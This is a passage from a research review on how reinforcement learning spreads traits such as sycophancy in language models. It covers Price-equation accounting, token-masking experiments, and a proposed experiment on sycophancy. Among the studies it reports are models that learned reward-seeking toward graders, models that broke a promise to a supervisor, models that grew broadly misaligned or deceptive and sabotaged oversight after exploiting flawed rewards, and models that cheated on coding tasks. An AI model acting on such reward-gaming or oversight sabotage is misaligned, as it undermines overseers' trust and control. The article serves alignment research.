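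Once the model has chosen its opening, the reward is equally likely with or without the words of praise, so their expected advantage is zero. All of the increase in praise comes from the opening. An explanation in terms of a few tokens fits this case best and is easy to test here. If the opening explains the increase, responses with the same opening should contain as much praise after training as before.

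#### Shared parameters

An update to one prediction also changes predictions in other contexts, as the kernel describes, so a trait can grow on prompts that training never used. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a judge's scores can pass a trait to a student model that is writing something unrelated, such as numbers. In one Llama experiment, the path through the student's internal state at the first token accounted for 97–98% of the variation in the training gradient. The correlation between the scores and the trait also changed as the student's responses changed. In one Qwen experiment, it went from +0.26 to −0.38 during training, so a correlation measured at the start of a run may not last.

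#### Chance

In a small group of responses, a trait unrelated to reward can still correlate with it by chance. If four of eight responses show the trait and four are rewarded at random, at least three of the rewarded responses will show the trait in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 24%. The group in the worked example is therefore weak evidence that its trait was connected with reward. These chance correlations mostly cancel over many groups, but a finite training run can leave a net change in the trait, much as gene frequencies drift in a small population.

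A trait that is already common, even by accident, can also grow at the expense of an equally good alternative. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how training can exaggerate a model's initial preference between two ways of completing a task that earn the same reward. Suppose a model succeeds in a cheerful style 40% of the time, succeeds in a neutral style 10% of the time and fails otherwise. If each outcome has its own score, the policy gradient changes that score in proportion to the outcome's probability times its advantage, which is 0.20 for the cheerful style and 0.05 for the neutral one. A step of size 1 would increase the ratio of cheerful to neutral successes from 4 to about 4.6.

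### From accounting to prediction

Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured trait changes in both of Soubki and colleagues' language-model experiments. In the arithmetic experiment, the estimated total change in sycophancy differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition, averaged over three runs. The other experiment tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on maths word problems. The researchers trained only the layers above the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. Across training steps, the correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98, and the slope was 1.02.

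However, the equation is an identity, and the estimates use the probabilities from after each step. A close match therefore shows that the researchers sampled enough responses to estimate both sides, but it isn't a test that a theory could have failed. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a method of accounting rather than forecasting.

A feature's correlation with reward before training generally predicted whether the feature would rise or fall, but not how far. The features mostly levelled off after three to five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

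Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) goes further and forecasts changes before they happen. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and its developers wanted to know which habits from supervised fine-tuning would survive reinforcement learning. Let $p$ be the share of responses that show a behaviour, and let $g$ be how far their average reward exceeds that of the other responses, in standard deviations within a group. The average advantage is then $g(1-p)$ with the behaviour and $-gp$ without it. Each of the two options gets a push in proportion to how often it appears, so the log-odds $L$ of the behaviour change at the rate

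$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx k\,p\,g(1-p)+k\,(1-p)\,g\,p=2k\,g\,p(1-p)$$

Here $k$ is a constant that depends on the training method, and $g\,p(1-p)$ is the covariance of the behaviour with GRPO's advantage. In the worked example, $g=1$ and $p=0.5$, so the covariance is 0.25, as before. With the same $g$, a behaviour that appears in 1% of responses would gain log-odds about 25 times more slowly, and a behaviour that never appears could not grow.

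Reflection fitted the constant on one completed run and reused it for others. Across 318 runs, a related equation predicted the improvement in each component of the reward with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the starting model's best score in several attempts. Training targets rewards directly, so these figures don't show how well the method predicts an untargeted trait. The company also reports that the equation correctly predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress unwanted behaviours. Reflection used the forecasts to reduce unnecessary formatting and heavy use of templates, which are much simpler habits than deference or dishonesty.

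The forecast also treats a behaviour as a single choice between two options, and predicts that a behaviour with no reward advantage will stay at its original level. It can account for growth through a shared earlier choice, because that produces a difference in reward, but it omits growth by chance and the effects of training on unrelated prompts.

### Broad changes from a single score

The best evidence that rewards can produce a broad disposition comes from two OpenAI studies. Wang and colleagues, who identified the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, separately for insecure code and for health, legal and car-maintenance advice. As training continued, the models became more misaligned on 44 prompts, such as a question about what they would do as ruler of the world. They also became less coherent, so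 the researchers used the latest checkpoint at which under 5% of answers were incoherent.

In this experiment, the model wrote every answer itself instead of imitating another model's bad answers, and the grader supplied only a score. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the trained models described themselves in their reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona. Adopting that persona could be an earlier choice that leads to both the wrong advice and the malice. But the grader never scored answers to the unrelated test prompts, so the tendency must have spread to them through shared parameters.

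The effect was much stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, but safety training made little difference in supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own responses. Selection would work this way, since it can only amplify what the model already writes. Misconduct spread less widely in models that learned to exploit flaws in real coding tasks. They became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

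In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour also spreads. They wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and a grader scored each response against criteria for the relevant trait. They replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture with these conversations, and trained a comparison model on the ordinary mixture with the same amount of computation.

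The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 alignment and health evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. A stricter experiment limited the added conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across the 19. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

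To separate the effect of the rewards from that of the prompts, Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a control that kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven. So the conversations were not enough without rewards for the traits. The error bars reflect variation between test samples rather than between training runs, so the smaller differences are less certain than they look.

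These results are hard to explain if rewarding a response only changes what the model says in similar situations. But "beneficial behaviour" may not be a single disposition. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.107. The main shared component explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% expected by chance, which suggests that the models' tendencies overlap somewhat but far from completely.

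The trained traits were also harder to remove. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08 in the model with trait training and by 0.36 in a model that had not gone through this reinforcement learning. The trait rewards may not be responsible for the difference, because the ordinary mixture alone might have had the same effect.

### Learning to please the grader

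A model might also learn to work out what earns reward and do that. This strategy earns reward in almost any environment where the model can guess the grading rule, even if no developer wants it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls it reward-seeking and measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

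In one experiment, two copies of a model are fine-tuned on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a particular coding construct and the developer prefers the alternative. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy uses the construct than the second. If the first uses it in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the graders' favour. The conflict between the graders and the developer matters because a model told only about the graders' preference might assume that the user shares it.

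The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more than the early one's on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. Whether it kept the promise depended on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

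To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested an open model that other researchers had trained to exploit flawed rewards. The trained model's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model with weaker training of this kind changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests using the method for other dispositions that a model might hide when it suspects a test.

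The o3 result may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the measurement on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. This was a single attempt made during a training course, so it doesn't overturn the original result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

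*Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation for such differences. Its toy model compares reward-seeking with skills that work in only one environment. Suppose there are 100 environments, and learning in one carries over to each of the others at 5% strength. A strategy that works everywhere is then reinforced nearly six times as strongly as it would be by one environment alone, while a local skill gains nothing from the other 99. Varied training can therefore favour reward-seeking even if it is rare at first. This requires reward-seeking to improve performance and to transfer at least as well as the local skills. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a reward-seeker. Because it classifies whole responses, its result would be the same whether a language model expressed reward-seeking in one sentence of its reasoning or throughout.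 One reader suggested including how much training each skill takes to learn. That would favour reward-seeking if it achieved the same performance with less training, but not if it depended on the local skills anyway.

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduced a formal framework for studying such pressures. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers report that it held up across different reinforcement-learning pipelines, and they want to use such measurements to test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

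### The same change at two scales

The whole-response account doesn't compete with the decomposition by position, because one can be derived from the other. The logarithm of $\omega$ is the sum of the changes in log-probability at each position. For a small update, $\omega-1$ is approximately the same sum, and the covariance splits accordingly:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)\approx\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{Cov}\big(\Delta\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\;s\big)$$

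We can replace $s$ with $q_t$, the chance that the finished response shows the trait, by averaging over everything the model might write after position $t$. Each term then becomes that position's contribution in the earlier decomposition.

The Price equation is exact even for a large update. In the invented model with a single decisive choice, training multiplied the probability of responses with the agreeable word by 2 and that of the others by 0.57, and the covariance exactly equals the 24-point rise. In the model with the scattered phrase, the covariance is 25 points, whereas adding up the positions to first order gave 31. The two covariances are nearly equal, although one change came from a single position and the other from 200. Selection on whole responses can therefore explain why a trait grew without showing whether the growth was local.

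The accounts can conflict only if someone adds a further claim, such as that a few positions supply most of the sum or that one internal state moves all the terms together. Soubki and colleagues calculated $\omega$ from token probabilities, so they could have checked the first claim by keeping those terms separate to see where the trait grew. In the arithmetic experiment, each response was one letter between fixed tags, so almost all of the growth in sycophancy must have come from that letter. Nobody seems to have published a token-by-token breakdown for the longer responses in which OpenAI's models became more malicious or more honest.

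## What happens when reinforcement learning is confined to some positions?

Reinforcement learning can reward a whole response and still update the model at only some of its tokens. An experimenter gives each position a weight $w_t$ of 1 or 0 and maximises

$$J_w(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,A_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that generated the responses, and training treats the weights and advantages as fixed. The model still generates every token, and the reward still depends on all of them. As in loss masking, the masked tokens stay in the context.

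If the mask $w_t$ depends only on the text before position $t$, the remaining terms are the same on average as in ordinary training. A mask that also depends on which token the model picked can add a bias. Suppose a response is already going better than the rest of its group, and two next words are equally likely and equally good. Ordinary training makes whichever word the model samples more likely, and over many samples these effects cancel. If the mask always removes the update for one of the words, the other becomes more likely even though choosing it doesn't increase the reward.

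### Training on the most uncertain fifth

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They selected positions by entropy:

$$H_t=-\sum_i\pi_\theta(i\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi_\theta(i\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In more than a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B, about half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The tokens at the uncertain positions, which Wang and colleagues call forking tokens, were typically words such as "however", "suppose" and "since". The most predictable tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Lowering the sampling temperature only at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others, so the model benefits from variety at forking tokens.

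They then trained three Qwen3 base models on maths problems with DAPO. In each batch they ranked all the tokens by entropy and kept the policy gradient only for the top 20%. The cut-off applied to the whole batch, so more than 20% of a response's tokens could be kept if many of them had high entropy. The table compares this with ordinary DAPO. The average covers six maths benchmarks, and the last column gives the average response length in tokens.

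| Model | Average score, all tokens → top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens → top 20% | Length, all tokens → top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.7 → 54.2 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| 14B | 61.4 → 64.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| 32B | 66.6 → 70.7 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

When Wang and colleagues removed the gradient from four fifths of the tokens, the smallest model did no worse and the larger two did better. The 32-billion-parameter model also did better on programming problems, which were not the focus of its training. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the excluded 80% of tokens substantially reduced its performance. That model did about as well with the most uncertain 10% or 50% of tokens as with the most uncertain 20%. The researchers suggest that the uncertain positions help because they keep the model exploring different lines of reasoning.

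The failure of training on the other 80% of tokens is weaker evidence about position than it appears, because predictable tokens produce much smaller gradients than improbable ones. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient 409% as large as the full gradient, while tokens with a probability above 0.8 produced one 50% as large. (The gradient from some tokens can be larger than the full gradient if the gradients from the other tokens partly cancel it.) The two conditions in the 80/20 experiment therefore differed in the strength of the training signal as well as its position.

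A fifth of the tokens is also a lot. In a response of 7,227 tokens, it comes to more than 1,400 positions.

### Later tests

The improvement over ordinary training has not been reproduced in smaller models. In *Which Tokens Matter?*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied the 20% rule to GRPO with three Qwen2.5 base models and tested them on six sets of competition problems. Average accuracy went from 12.2% to 11.6% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 18.5% to 17.9% at 3 billion and from 29.1% to 29.9% at 7 billion. Masking 80% of the tokens therefore changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in each model, and these are single runs, so the differences could easily be noise. Training capped responses at 4,096 tokens, far below the 20,480 that Wang and colleagues allowed, which may have left less room for exploration to improve accuracy.

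Lv and colleagues propose a different rule that compares the sampled token's probability with the entropy at its position and drops tokens that are unusually predictable or surprising. It beat ordinary GRPO by 2 to 3 points. However, they chose a different upper limit for each model size, and the gains over GRPO across all the limits they tried ranged from 0.1 to 3.3 points. Choosing the best of three settings on the same benchmarks used to report the gain tends to overstate it. Their rule also depends on the sampled token, so it can introduce the bias described above.

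Does it matter which tokens are kept? The comparison of different shares of tokens in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* does not include a random 20%, but Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a random half in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*. They divided each kept token's contribution to the gradient by its probability of being kept, so that the masked gradient equalled the full one on average. They also tried training on only the first half of every response, without this correction. In a third method, they applied the correction but trained on an opening section of random length. The table gives average accuracy over five runs with Qwen3-8B.

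| Trained positions | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.8% | 25.7% | 20.2% |
| Random half | 76.8% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| Opening of random length | 76.4% | 23.6% | 20.1% |
| Always the first half | 63.3% | 19.0% | 15.9% |

In this model, training on a random half of the positions worked as well as training on all of them. In an older maths model, the random half scored lower on AIME 2024 (19.0% against 25.9%), though the intervals overlapped. These results are expected mathematically, because the correction leaves the gradient unchanged on average and adds only noise. A random mask also cannot show that learning is local, because over thousands of responses every kind of position is sometimes included in the loss.

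Training on only the first half of the response was not enough, even though that half contains the opening words that matter so much in the token-swapping experiments. A model trained this way never receives a direct signal about how to check its work or state its answer, and evidently too little of the update from the first half carried over through the shared weights to make up for this. The loss was mostly in reliability, since the model solved about as many problems as the fully trained one when given 16 attempts.

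*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) masked the final answer, at the opposite end of the response. Its method uses no answer key and rewards a response when its answer agrees with others in the group. Models trained on such rewards tend to collapse, eventually giving the same answer to every question. To prevent this, the method removed the policy gradient from the final-answer tokens and kept it on the reasoning tokens. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.2% to 75.0%, compared with 75.1% when correct answers were used as the reward.

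The answers improved without direct training on the answer tokens, much as De la Fuente and Conmy's model learned to box its answers under a masked loss. The trained model may write better reasoning that would lead even the original model to the right answer, or the updated weights may have changed how the model gets from reasoning to an answer. Giving the original and trained models the same unfinished reasoning and comparing their answers would distinguish between these explanations.

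Wu, George and colleagues trained on forking tokens in a similar setting without an answer key, using a method called SPINE (unrelated to the sycophancy benchmark of that name). They set a separate entropy cut-off for each response instead of using a fixed 20%. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 58.0% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 52.9% when trained on every token. SPINE also keeps the entropy of the selected tokens within a set range, so the mask may not account for the whole gain.

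### Uncertain tokens are mostly not plans

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, checked whether uncertain tokens decide where the reasoning goes, as the name "forks" suggests. They identified planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", by taking sequences of three to five words from successful solutions, grouping those with similar meanings, and keeping the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Most tokens in these phrases had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were in planning phrases. Many of the others reflected a choice between wordings.

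The list of phrases is not exhaustive, and a step in a calculation can be decisive without being a plan. Even so, the finding is evidence against the most natural reading of the 80/20 result. A model can assign similar probabilities to "so" and "thus" even when the choice between them doesn't affect the outcome.

The same paper gives planning tokens extra weight in training by adding a fifth of the advantage's absolute value to the advantage. On AIME 2024, a 4-billion-parameter base model trained this way scored 31.0, compared with 24.9 with ordinary GRPO, but a Llama model scored slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO. The other tokens kept their normal weight, so the experiment can't show whether training on planning tokens alone would be enough.

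Besides redirecting credit, the extra weight teaches the model to write more planning phrases, even where they made no difference to the reward. For example, if two responses succeed with a reward of 1 and six fail with a reward of 0, their advantages are 0.75 and −0.25, because the paper subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. For planning tokens, the extra weight changes these to 0.9 and −0.2. If all eight responses contain the same planning phrase, the ordinary advantages on it add up to zero, but the modified ones add up to 0.6, so the model learns to use the phrase more. Some of the improvement may come from this effect.

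### Broader preferences

Maths accuracy is a narrow training target. The closest experiments on broader behaviour use preference data, which pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response.

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi and colleagues shortened both responses in each preference pair before training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization. Later tokens cannot affect a language model's predictions at earlier ones, so cutting off the end of a response is equivalent to masking it in the training loss. A judge model then compared each model's full answers with a baseline's. The original model had a length-corrected win rate of 21.5%. Training on full responses raised this to 24.9%, training on the first half to 25.2%, and training on the first 40% to 24.9%. Training on only the first quarter gave no benefit, with a win rate of 21.1%.

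The early part of a response therefore contains most of what this kind of training uses, but the first quarter alone is too little. The total gain was also only about 3.5 points. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated data may improve benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people value.

They also trained separate reward models to pick the more honest of two responses. Accuracy was 87% with full responses, 88% with the first half and 76% with only the first tenth. The more honest response can therefore often be identified early, but this doesn't show that a model trained on the first tenth would be honest, because a response could begin with a careful tone and still invent a citation later.

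Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The length-corrected win rate of a Mistral model rose from 12.9% to 24.7%. This effect is much larger, but it may have little to do with early tokens, because the shorter response in each pair stays whole and equal lengths stop the model from learning that longer answers are better.

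*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2025) is more selective, training only on tokens to which the model gives a lower probability than the average for that response. These tokens made up about 40% of the total at the start of training and 45–49% by the end. The comparison method, SimPO, uses the average log-probability over all tokens. The table shows length-corrected win rates for two base models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

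| Tokens used in preference training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.9% |
| All (SimPO) | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| Low-probability tokens (ConfPO) | 28.9% | 28.3% |
| Same share, chosen at random | 23.3% | 24.0% |

In ConfPO, training on high-probability tokens alone taught the model to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones using those tokens, but it did not improve the model's win rate. Low-probability tokens also have larger gradients, so this result has the same ambiguity as the 80/20 experiment.

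Training on randomly selected tokens did worse than training on all of them, but it still delivered about 83–85% of SimPO's gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on careful selection. The shortfall differs from Sang and colleagues' result, probably because the loss functions differ. SimPO subtracts one response's average log-probability from the other's and passes the difference through a nonlinear function, so dropping tokens also changes how much each pair counts.

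These results from preference training may not carry over to reinforcement learning, although both use judgements about whole responses. Preference training uses a fixed set of texts, written before training begins by the model itself or by other models. When other models wrote them, a low probability may only mean that the wording is unfamiliar. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses after each update, so a change to an early choice also changes the contexts of later choices and the resulting rewards. Such a change can therefore compound in a way that a fixed dataset doesn't allow.

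A win rate is also a poor measure of a disposition, because a model could win more comparisons by giving more accurate, better organised or more flattering answers.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a study that confines the policy gradient to selected positions and then measures sycophancy, honesty or another disposition. In the nearest test, a student model learned sycophancy from a teacher's outputs. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* measured how much more the student agreed with claims it could recognise as false than with true ones, so that a general habit of saying "yes" would cancel out. Masking up to 1,000 vocabulary items that best predicted agreement or disagreement did not remove the sycophancy. But the student learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the mask removed words from the loss wherever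 they occurred instead of selecting positions where the choice of token mattered.

If an experiment found that updating 5% of positions made a model as sycophantic as updating all of them, the trait would be local in training signal. Training could still have changed the model's computation at the other positions, because the model uses the same weights at every position.

In the invented model with the scattered phrase, full training raised the phrase's score by 0.77 at each of 200 positions, and the trait went from 33% to 58% of responses. Suppose training instead covers only 20 of those positions and raises the score there by the same amount. If every position had its own parameters, the trait would reach only 36%. If one shared parameter set the score everywhere, the score would rise equally at the other 180 positions, and the trait would reach 58%.

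### A decisive experiment

Agreement with a user's mistake would be a good disposition to test because a reply can show it by endorsing the claim, which is close to a yes-or-no choice, or through praise and softened criticism, which come in degrees. Training would use only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and a grader would reward whole replies for deference. The model would restate the question before answering, so that it doesn't decide whether to agree in the first few tokens. A second set of runs could reward candour instead.

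1. **Train at all positions.** Confirm that both agreement and praise increase on new prompts.
2. **Find the pivotal positions.** Finish replies 100 times from each position and record how far the choice of token changes the outcome. For a 200-token reply this takes about 2 million tokens, so 1,000 replies would take 2 billion. That is too expensive to repeat for every response in training. A classifier could learn from these replies to predict pivotal positions from the model's internal state just before it chooses a token. The experimenter would have to check it against fresh resampling as the model changes.
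3. **Train separate copies on different positions.** One copy learns from the most pivotal 5%, one from the earliest 5%, one from a random 5%, and one from everything except the pivotal positions. The early and random sets should exclude pivotal positions, and the random set should match the pivotal set in entropy. Otherwise the comparison would again mix up uncertainty with importance.
4. **Equalise the updates.** At each step, every copy's weights should move the same distance. Rescaling the gradient is not enough, because Adam largely undoes a uniform rescaling. Any penalty for drifting from the original model should apply only at the trained positions.

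Updates of equal size can still differ in how much useful signal they contain. If the tokens at a set of positions don't affect the reward, their gradient is mostly noise, and scaling it up might damage the model without teaching it anything. The experimenter should also track ordinary accuracy and check how similar the gradients from two halves of each batch are. Several runs per condition would show how much the results vary by chance.

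The experimenter then runs three tests on each copy. The first uses new prompts, on other subjects and in longer conversations, and counts agreement and compliments separately. Another covers positions that were left out of training. The experimenter gives both the original and trained models the same replies, written by the original model, and compares the probability that each would begin a compliment at a masked position. Because the text is identical, a changed opening can't have caused the difference.

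In the last test, cross-sampling, the trained model writes the reply, but the original model supplies the token at each pivotal position. A control with the same number of swaps at other positions would show whether mixing two models disrupts the text by itself.

The table sets out what three simplified accounts predict. The third supposes that training changes many positions independently, with no shared state behind them.

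| Test | A few decisive choices | A shared internal state | Many separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on pivotal positions | Nearly the full increase | Nearly the full increase | Small increase |
| Train on early positions | Little change | Increase, if those tokens affect the reward | Small increase |
| Train on random positions | Little change | Increase, if those tokens affect the reward | Small increase |
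| Train on all but the pivotal positions | Little change | Increase, including at pivotal positions | Nearly the full increase |
| Check untrained positions after pivotal training | No change on identical text | Compliments more likely | No change on identical text |
| Force the original pivotal choices in the fully trained model | Agreement and praise return to their old levels | Agreement falls, but extra praise remains | Little change |

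The decisive-choice and shared-state accounts both predict success with the pivotal positions, so that result would not distinguish them. Most of the evidence for telling them apart would come from the last two rows. Agreement and praise might also behave differently, with agreement depending on one choice and praise on a state that affects the whole reply. A single score for sycophancy would then hide the difference.

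If training only at the pivotal positions failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the classifier might have chosen the wrong positions. Before training, the experimenter should check that changing the tokens at those positions changes the original model's answers.

A simpler version could test capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects without giving a reason. If the model must open its next reply by saying whether it stands by its answer, the experimenter needs no classifier to locate the decision. The experimenter would train one copy of the model only on that opening statement and another only on the text after it. The experimenter could then have both copies continue a reply that begins by standing by the answer, and count how often they apologise, hedge or praise the user for asking.
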